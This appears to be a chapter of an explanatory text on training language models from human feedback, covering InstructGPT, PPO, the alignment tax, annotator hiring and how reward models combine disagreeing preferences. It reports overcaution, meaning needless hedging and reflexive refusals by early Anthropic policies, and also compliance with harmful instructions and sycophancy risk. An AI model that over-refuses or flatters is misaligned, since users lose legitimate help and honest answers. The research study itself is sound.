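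The researchers tested the model's finished summaries using the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in its training data. Two annotators read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%, and human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. The model's summaries often read like lists of events and attributed actions to the wrong characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

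Some of these faults came from the decomposition. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, seeing only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage. Annotators were supposed to judge each summary only against the text in front of them, so at the next step up they would have marked a summary that repeated the proposal as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have liked annotators to be able to consult the book, but this would have complicated the software and made the task harder, and the model could not take in enough text at once to do the same. Even with access to the book, summaries might still omit a clue in a detective story that looks trivial until the last chapter, or a resentment that builds up through details too small for any one summary to include.

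Annotators also agreed with each other less often when the lower-step summaries they worked from were less coherent. This may partly explain why training on every step of the process was no better than training only on the opening section of each book, although Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug in their code or chance differences between training runs.

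## How did InstructGPT turn a language model into an assistant?

The models in the summarisation studies each did one job, but an assistant has to handle whatever a user types, whether that is a request for science-fiction recommendations, a half-written email, or a table of courses with an instruction to list their titles. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method OpenAI had developed for summaries to this whole range of requests. Summarisation made up only 4% of the prompts for which they collected rankings. About 46% were requests for new writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11% were requests for ideas.

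The researchers trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has the same size and design as the GPT-3 model they compared it with.

### Where the prompts came from

To train a model to follow instructions, the researchers needed realistic instructions, and GPT-3's customers rarely wrote any. For example, someone who wanted baby names would start a numbered list with Alfred and Theo and let the model continue it. So annotators wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were tasks they invented, some were instructions followed by several worked examples, and some were based on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

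OpenAI trained an early model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it in early 2021. People could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts for training. Most of the later prompts came from the Playground. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user, removed personal information from the training prompts, and tested the finished models on prompts from customers whose data they had not trained on.

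### Demonstrations and rankings

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, annotators wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They had also written nearly 90% of those prompts, so the model mostly learned to imitate answers to invented requests. Customers supplied about 80% of the prompts for the second step and all of them for the third.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on the demonstrations for 16 passes. After one pass, the models were getting worse at predicting demonstrations they hadn't seen, which is normally a sign to stop. The researchers continued because further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. A model can give better answers even as it gets worse at predicting an annotator's exact words.

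In the second step, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from models trained only on demonstrations, and some came from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, while choosing between two answers gives only 1.

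These comparisons overlap heavily, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them separately, they updated the reward model on the same answer up to eight times in one pass through the data. The model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. The researchers solved this by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch, so that they contributed to a single update. This also took much less computation, because the reward model had to score each of the nine answers only once for all 36 pairs.

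The penalty for one prompt x is

loss = −1 / (K(K−1)/2) × sum over all pairs of log( sigmoid( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer) ) )

This is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, with r as the reward model's score and a fraction added at the front. The fraction turns the sum into an average, so a prompt with 36 comparisons counts no more than one with 6. The researchers left out ties.

Ouyang et al. (2022) used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of all three sizes, the largest of which had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences better, but its training was unstable and using it would have required much more computing power.

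### What PPO does

In the third step, the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the policy against the reward model, with about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The policy produced 256,000 answers during training, or about eight per prompt.

PPO makes the words in better-than-expected answers more likely and the words in worse-than-expected answers less likely. The expectation comes from another model, the value function, which estimates partway through an answer how much reward will follow. InstructGPT's value function started as a copy of the reward model. If the estimate rises after a phrase, PPO gives that phrase some of the credit. The reward model gives only one score per answer, so PPO has to estimate how much each part contributed to it.

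The difficulty is deciding how far to move after each batch. The batch shows how good the old policy's answers were, and that evidence becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by removing the incentive for large changes. For each token, their method calculates

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

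The ratio is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected things went after that token. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest endpoint. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2, as in Schulman and colleagues' preferred setting, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

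Suppose the old policy gave a word a probability of 10% and its advantage is 1. Raising the probability to 12% increases the result from 1 to 1.2, but raising it further gains nothing more on this batch. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability below 8% likewise gains nothing. Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If a word with an advantage of −1 has risen from 10% to 15%, the formula gives −1.5 instead of the clipped −1.2, so lowering the probability still improves the result.

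Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. The average score with clipping was 0.82. It was −0.39 without any limit on changes to the policy, mainly because training on one task left the policy much worse than random.

Clipping only limits how far the policy moves from the previous one. That reference point is updated after each batch, so hundreds of small changes could still take the model far from normal English. The KL penalty discourages this drift because it is measured against a fixed reference model.

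### The full objective

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning tries to maximise

average over answers of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average over pretraining text of log π(text)

Here π is the policy, π(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_SFT is the reference model. The bracket contains the reward-model score minus the KL penalty, as in the 2019 work on summaries. The last term is new and rewards the policy for predicting passages from GPT-3's original training data, so the model continues to train on next-token prediction while it learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues call this version PPO-ptx, and it is the version they refer to as InstructGPT. They set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy produced.

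The penalty can change which answer training favours. Suppose the policy produces two answers to the same prompt. The first scores 2.0 on the reward model and has a log-ratio of 30, so the policy is about ten trillion times as likely as the reference model to write it. In an answer of 100 tokens, this requires each token to be only about 35% more likely on average. The net reward is 2.0 − 0.02 × 30 = 1.4. The second answer scores 1.8 with a log-ratio of 5, for a net reward of 1.8 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.7. Training therefore favours the second answer, although the first scores higher on the reward model.

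The right value of β depends on how trustworthy the reward model is. In the researchers' tests, people gave the best ratings to models trained with a β of about 0.01 or 0.02. Removing the penalty or raising β to 2 gave poor results.

### Did people prefer the result?

Annotators preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples of instructions and answers. Training on demonstrations alone worked better than this prompting, and adding reinforcement learning improved the results further.

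The test prompts favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts written for GPT-3, and the results were similar. Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The researchers also tried a cheaper alternative, which was to train GPT-3 on existing academic datasets rewritten as instructions. They used about a million examples from each of two large collections, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Academic datasets concentrate on tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and short-answer questions, but these made up only about 18% of customers' use of the API.

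InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, it added other information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence on general truthfulness is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their detailed results they call the improvement small, though statistically significant. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse on these questions than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though people had preferred its answers to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

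InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3 on bias. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and counted a model as unbiased if it gave both sentences the same probability. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT favoured one sentence in each pair more strongly, which counts as more bias on this measure, even though the sentences it favoured didn't consistently follow stereotypes.

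Training InstructGPT took little computing power compared with training GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest version used 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations a second. Fine-tuning on demonstrations used another 4.9, while training the original GPT-3 used 3,640. These figures leave out the annotators' time. Even so, human feedback was a much cheaper way to improve responses to customers' requests than making the model 100 times larger.

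### The alignment tax

Training the model to behave as people want also made it worse at some other tasks, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. A high tax would give developers a reason to use the original model instead. The table gives Ouyang and colleagues' results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples. The benchmarks are scored differently, but the maximum on each is 100.

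| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO without pretraining text | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but the mixing helped very little on DROP. When the prompt included worked examples, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP, so some of the ability that seemed lost was still there and only needed a clearer prompt.

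Reinforcement learning may not have caused all the decline. A model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8 on DROP without worked examples, almost as far below GPT-3 as the models in the table. But it wasn't the exact model that reinforcement learning started from, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Ouyang and colleagues tested a stronger KL penalty as a remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 itself as the reference. Even at 100 times the usual strength, the penalty didn't fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts rarely call on. The pretraining text covers a much wider range, but the researchers warn that mixing it in could also bring back some of the bad behaviour it contains.

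### False premises, hedging and harmful requests

InstructGPT sometimes accepted absurd premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, but that some experts believed a sock helped the brain leave its altered state. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

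InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed several possibilities, with the pumpkin's complete obliteration last. The researchers attribute this to having told annotators to reward humility about what a model knows. Annotators probably favoured cautious answers, the reward model learned to score caution highly, and the policy then hedged even on simple questions. InstructGPT also struggled with requests that combined several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

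Ouyang and colleagues thought that InstructGPT's greatest limitation was perhaps that, in most cases, it followed an instruction even if doing so could cause harm. Its training had made it better at following instructions, whether harmful or not. When told to complete sentences in the most biased and offensive way possible, the largest InstructGPT model averaged 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. With no instruction either way, the two were about equally toxic.

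While collecting training data for InstructGPT, the researchers told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this order for the final evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They left refusals for later work, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its purpose. For example, someone may want offensive text to train a filter that detects it. A model that learns to refuse may also start refusing innocent requests.

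### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI company, took up the problem of refusals in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators talked with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, annotators asked for help with any task they liked and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one in training.

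The two goals conflicted. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would prefer on the other measure. A reward model trained only to prefer helpful answers, for example, will tend to favour the more useful plan for a robbery.

Combining the two sets of data worked better but took some adjustment. Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal earns a high harmlessness score and is easier to learn than helpfulness, which requires a different answer to each question.

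The way they had collected the data made this worse. Annotators always continued with the more harmful reply, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a very good response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to act something like a hostage negotiator, explaining what is wrong with the request and perhaps talking the person out of it, but it learned to shut the conversation down. As a partial fix, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also recommended that annotators choose the best reply to a harmful request in future.

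Larger models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest reward model but only 1.5% for their largest. They suggest that a larger model can better tell a reasonable request from a harmful one, and so apply a different standard to each. Annotators judged the final assistant very helpful, and it was much harder to provoke into harmful behaviour than one trained on helpfulness alone.

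Bai and colleagues also found a different pattern of alignment tax. Their small models got worse on standard benchmarks after training, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed about the same when it did. They used no pretraining text during reinforcement learning, did not fine-tune on human demonstrations, and applied a KL penalty so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary. Part of the disagreement with Ouyang and colleagues comes from the choice of tests, since Anthropic's did not include SQuADv2, DROP or translation. But both teams used HellaSwag, and without pretraining text OpenAI's largest model got worse on it while Anthropic's improved. The tax therefore seems to depend on the training recipe and the task, and using human feedback does not always cause it.

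### Weekly rounds of new comparisons

Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that a reward model needs fresh comparisons as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues applied this to their assistant by retraining both the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for about five weeks, each time having annotators compare responses from the new policies. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 they already had.

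The new rounds took place because the reward model became less reliable at high scores. Early models seldom wrote excellent answers, so the reward model had few examples of how an excellent answer differs from a good one. Better policies supplied those examples, although their answers were harder to judge. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of annotators' choices on comparisons from the earliest models, but only 67% on those from the weekly rounds.

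To check that the gain didn't come just from having more data, the researchers trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from the earliest models. The second policy's were an even mixture from the earliest models, the weekly rounds, and an intermediate stage in which a reward model usually picked the best of 16 answers before annotators saw it. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy, though they may have improved during the project, which could account for some of the difference.

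### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's training followed the same three steps. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Annotators wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult a model's suggestions. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and added it to these conversations. For the reward model, it took conversations between annotators and the chatbot and had annotators rank alternative replies.

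In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the dialogue format let ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests. InstructGPT had been weak at the last two. OpenAI attributed the change to the format, but the announcement includes no experiment that separates the format's effect from that of the new data.

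## Who supplies the human judgements, and whose preferences do they record?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 people, whom it hired through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because it was easier to stay in close contact with a few people working full-time. The drawback was that a few dozen people, following one company's instructions, decided what counted as a good answer.

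### From hiring to ranking

Candidates took a screening test with four parts. They flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political content, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers checked how often candidates agreed with them on both tasks. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7. Finally, they said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used this last question to help assemble a team that could recognise offensive content in many areas.

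The rough pass marks for annotators were 75% agreement with OpenAI's researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, although the final choice was subjective. To be hired, annotators therefore had to judge answers much as the researchers did.

The written instructions narrowed the judgements further by asking for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, with examples of each. An answer shouldn't assume that "football" means American football. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear". Even in the final evaluations, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, annotators could favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't something like therapy or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather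 get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of an article about parrots. The annotator reads each summary separately, rates it from 1 to 7, and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether it follows the instruction and whether it gives harmful advice. The next screen shows all the summaries together, and the annotator ranks them from best to worst, with ties for those of similar quality. For a while the researchers also asked whether each answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because annotators had to guess too much about how someone would use the text.

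To save money, the researchers collected only one judgement for most comparisons. They found that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group hadn't taken the screening test, so there is no sign that screening raised agreement, although its main purpose was to find people who would notice sensitive content. With a single judgement per comparison, nobody can tell whether a surprising choice reflects a mistake, an unusual taste or a real difference in quality.

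Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether their reward model had learned only the preferences of particular annotators. They split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose data they had trained on. This small drop shows only that the models generalise to other people hired and instructed in the same way.

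### A million comparisons for Llama 2

Meta collected far more data for the chat version of its Llama 2 model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in weekly batches so that annotators were always judging recent versions of the model. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, and chose one. They also recorded whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta preferred pairs to longer rankings mainly because pairs allowed a wider variety of prompts.

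The annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, under different guidelines. For safety, they also marked whether each answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in the remaining 18%. Meta excluded from the reward model's training data every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer safer answers anyway. Some of those annotators may have made a mistake, but others may have thought the "safe" answer was a needless refusal.

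Meta also used the strength of each preference in training, changing the usual penalty to

loss = −log( sigmoid( r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) − m ) )

where m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, a margin of 1 raises the penalty from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

Agreement also varies with the strength labels, which a single overall figure doesn't show. On comparisons about helpfulness, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices that annotators had marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", close to the 50% expected by chance. Annotators also agreed with each other more on the clearer pairs.

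Meta bought demonstrations as well, but stopped at 27,540. Content managers read each one and approved it, corrected small mistakes or sent it back. Even so, the choice of vendor could markedly change the resulting model. The researchers checked 180 demonstrations against the fine-tuned model's answers and found that the model's were often as good, so they decided to put more of the annotators' time into comparisons.

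### How HelpSteer3-Preference handled disagreement

NVIDIA instead bought three to five judgements of each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting open dataset of 40,476 samples. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in any other language they judged. The United States supplied 57% of the annotators for general tasks but only 25% for coding, where India supplied 20% and Egypt 15%.

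Annotators rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could also mark that neither response was valid, in which case the researchers dropped the sample. For the rest, the researchers kept the three judgements closest together, averaged them and rounded the result. If those three differed by more than two points, they dropped the sample.

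Suppose five annotators answer −3, −2, −2, +1 and +2. The researchers would keep the first three, which average about −2.3, and record −2, meaning that the first response is better. The final label does not show that two of the five annotators preferred the second response.

Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large differences more than small ones. But they calculated it after removing the outlying judgements and the most disputed samples, so it describes the cleaned dataset rather than how often people originally agreed, and it isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%.

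The vendor may have affected the answers here too. Scale AI's annotators, who handled the general, science and coding tasks, often gave clear verdicts of −2 or +2. The translation company Translated supplied the annotators for the multilingual tasks, and their judgements clustered near zero. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality.

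### What a dataset costs

In *Preference Data*, Lambert says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. The data typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks settling what they want, and the buyer often throws out much of this early data. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the model improve. If its training software isn't ready by then, it has to keep paying for judgements of a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model, which he regards as a normal cost of the work.

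Buyers with money can't always get good data. Vendors tend to favour large or famous customers, and buyers may have to book weeks ahead to get people who can judge mathematics or code. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

All this makes the process hard for outsiders to study. By default, contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data. Many newcomers avoid the expense by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

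### Pay, harmful text and the move to experts

The InstructGPT researchers sent their annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. Six found the work repetitive. Unhappy annotators may have been less likely to reply. Wang and colleagues describe the pay policies of the vendors used for HelpSteer3-Preference but give no amounts. Scale AI considers skills and the local cost of living when setting pay, and Translated ensures that active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage.

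The best-known report on pay concerns people who labelled harmful text rather than comparing a chatbot's answers. In January 2023, *TIME* published an investigation by Billy Perrigo into workers in Kenya whom OpenAI had engaged through the outsourcing company Sama. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading and labelling passages that described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide, and workers told *TIME* that this had left them with lasting distress. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a separate detector, which could screen ChatGPT's outputs and remove such text from training data. The investigation therefore documents the labour behind ChatGPT's safety measures, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI paid people to rank answers.

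Preference work can also expose annotators to harmful text. Bai and colleagues had annotators provoke a model into bad behaviour, and Meta told its safety annotators to concentrate on hostile prompts. NVIDIA removed unsafe prompts and responses before annotators saw them. This protected the annotators, but a reward model can learn little about dangerous requests from the resulting dataset.

As models improved, developers increasingly needed people who could judge specialist work. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 data annotators, mostly generalists, while planning to hire many more specialists. The following month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Much of this work involves creating material rather than comparing responses.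 According to Lambert, the main uses of human data besides comparison are now writing prompts and producing tasks that are hard for the best models.

Buyers also have to make sure that the human data comes from humans. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had crowd workers summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers used a language model. This was a single small writing task, where pasting in a model's answer saves a lot of effort, so the rate may be quite different when workers choose between two answers. NVIDIA banned its annotators from using language models but let them search the web to check facts.

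### Who are we aligning to?

Ouyang and colleagues gave four answers to this question for their own model, InstructGPT. The most direct is that it was aligned to the preferences of its annotators, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

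InstructGPT was also aligned to the preferences of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Annotators' choices therefore often recorded OpenAI's policy as well as their own preferences.

OpenAI's customers influenced the model because their prompts determined which tasks it was trained on. These customers' interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps users on its site for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those users want. Annotators couldn't see where an answer would appear, so they couldn't take such differences into account.

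For most of the project, OpenAI chose those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the employees' networks. The customers were not representative of everyone who might use a language model, let alone everyone it might affect.

Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train one system that matched everybody's preferences. They suggested that some groups' views should perhaps count for more, for instance when a text disproportionately affects a minority.

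Another option is to ask users directly. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter their own prompts, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports around 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024. These users know what they meant by a prompt, whereas InstructGPT's annotators often had to guess. But they are self-selected, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Letting people judge answers to their own questions may also be a mistake, since they may reward a model for agreeing with them. Lambert lists this among the open questions about preference data and credits John Schulman, who worked on InstructGPT, with raising it.

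### What a single score does with disagreement

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it has to combine annotators' preferences somehow, even when they disagree. A larger and more varied group of annotators doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose a prompt has three answers, and 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer beats each of the others.

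| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so it would win a majority vote against either. But if annotators compare every pair equally often, B wins the most comparisons overall, because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then about 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C. Under those scores, 58% of annotators would be expected to choose B over A, but only 40% do. A policy trained to maximise the score would learn to produce B.

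Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds in general. A fitted Bradley-Terry score ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives, which amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates add up to its actual total. A higher score means a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank answers in the same order as their actual totals.

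The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that annotators compare every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Developers don't meet these conditions exactly, and unequal sampling can change the result. In the example, if annotators had compared only A and B, A would have come first. An answer's score therefore depends partly on which other answers the language model produced.

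Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the example, the hidden context is the annotator's group. It could also be the annotator's mood, or whether the annotator was told to choose the more helpful answer or the safer one.

Their example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. For a poorer student, that information could determine whether they can afford college. A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave the grants out.

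Collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. The problem goes away if the hidden factors behave like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

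Annotators could exploit the Borda count too. If everyone in the 60% group pretends to prefer C to B, A's total stays at 1.2, B's falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's rises to 1.0, so A wins. Just over a third of the group would be enough. To do this well, an annotator would need some idea of how others were voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues derived the incentive from voting theory, not from observing annotators who lied.

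### Choosing how to combine preferences

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should deliberately choose how to combine preferences. Social choice theorists study how groups can reach decisions from individual preferences, and have long compared voting rules. The paper proposes applying their work to questions such as whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

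Theory can describe the trade-offs in such a choice, but someone still has to judge what is fair. In the example above, majority rule picks A, which 40% of people rank last. The Borda count picks B, which nobody ranks last, and that may be better for an assistant that everyone has to share. But B wins only because C is among the options, even though nobody ranks C first.

A more modest response is to make the disagreement visible. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and

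P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. If some people love an answer and others hate it, the model can give it a middling average and a wide spread. An answer that everyone finds mediocre gets a similar average with a narrow spread.

The researchers tested their method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labelling which standard the annotators had used for each. The test included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second version of the new method, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, initially did so for 32%. When the researchers instead ranked answers by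 a score near the bottom of each answer's range, the figure fell to 13%. With this ranking, the model still predicted 66% of annotators' choices about helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

The researchers tested the method only on reward models and didn't train a chatbot on the cautious scores. The disagreement in the data also came largely from two sets of instructions, so the results don't show whether the method works as well for disagreements over religion or politics. Ranking by the worst likely score would tend to favour answers that offend nobody.

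### Keeping track of who said what

Researchers can only study disagreement between people if they know who made each judgement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included groups of 300 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first described their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then talked to models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample still leaned towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

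With such data, a developer can try to give each person a model suited to them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether people like the result. They invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a standard version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM preferences together
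- a version of it trained to adapt to each participant's own ratings
- a Llama model with no further training, given a written description of the participant

The third model learned a short string of numbers for each person, and the software placed this string in front of that person's prompts. The model built each string by mixing a shared set of components in different proportions, so people with similar tastes could benefit from each other's ratings. It used a generic string for anyone who wasn't in its training data.

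Participants preferred both models with extra training to the standard model and to the one with a written description. But the individually adapted model was only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's preferences together. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can pick up some differences between people indirectly, because people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. The PRISM ratings may also have been too few, at about 45 per person, or too old, since participants had given them two years earlier. The small gain shows only that this method and these ratings captured little of the difference between people, not that people want much the same thing from an assistant.

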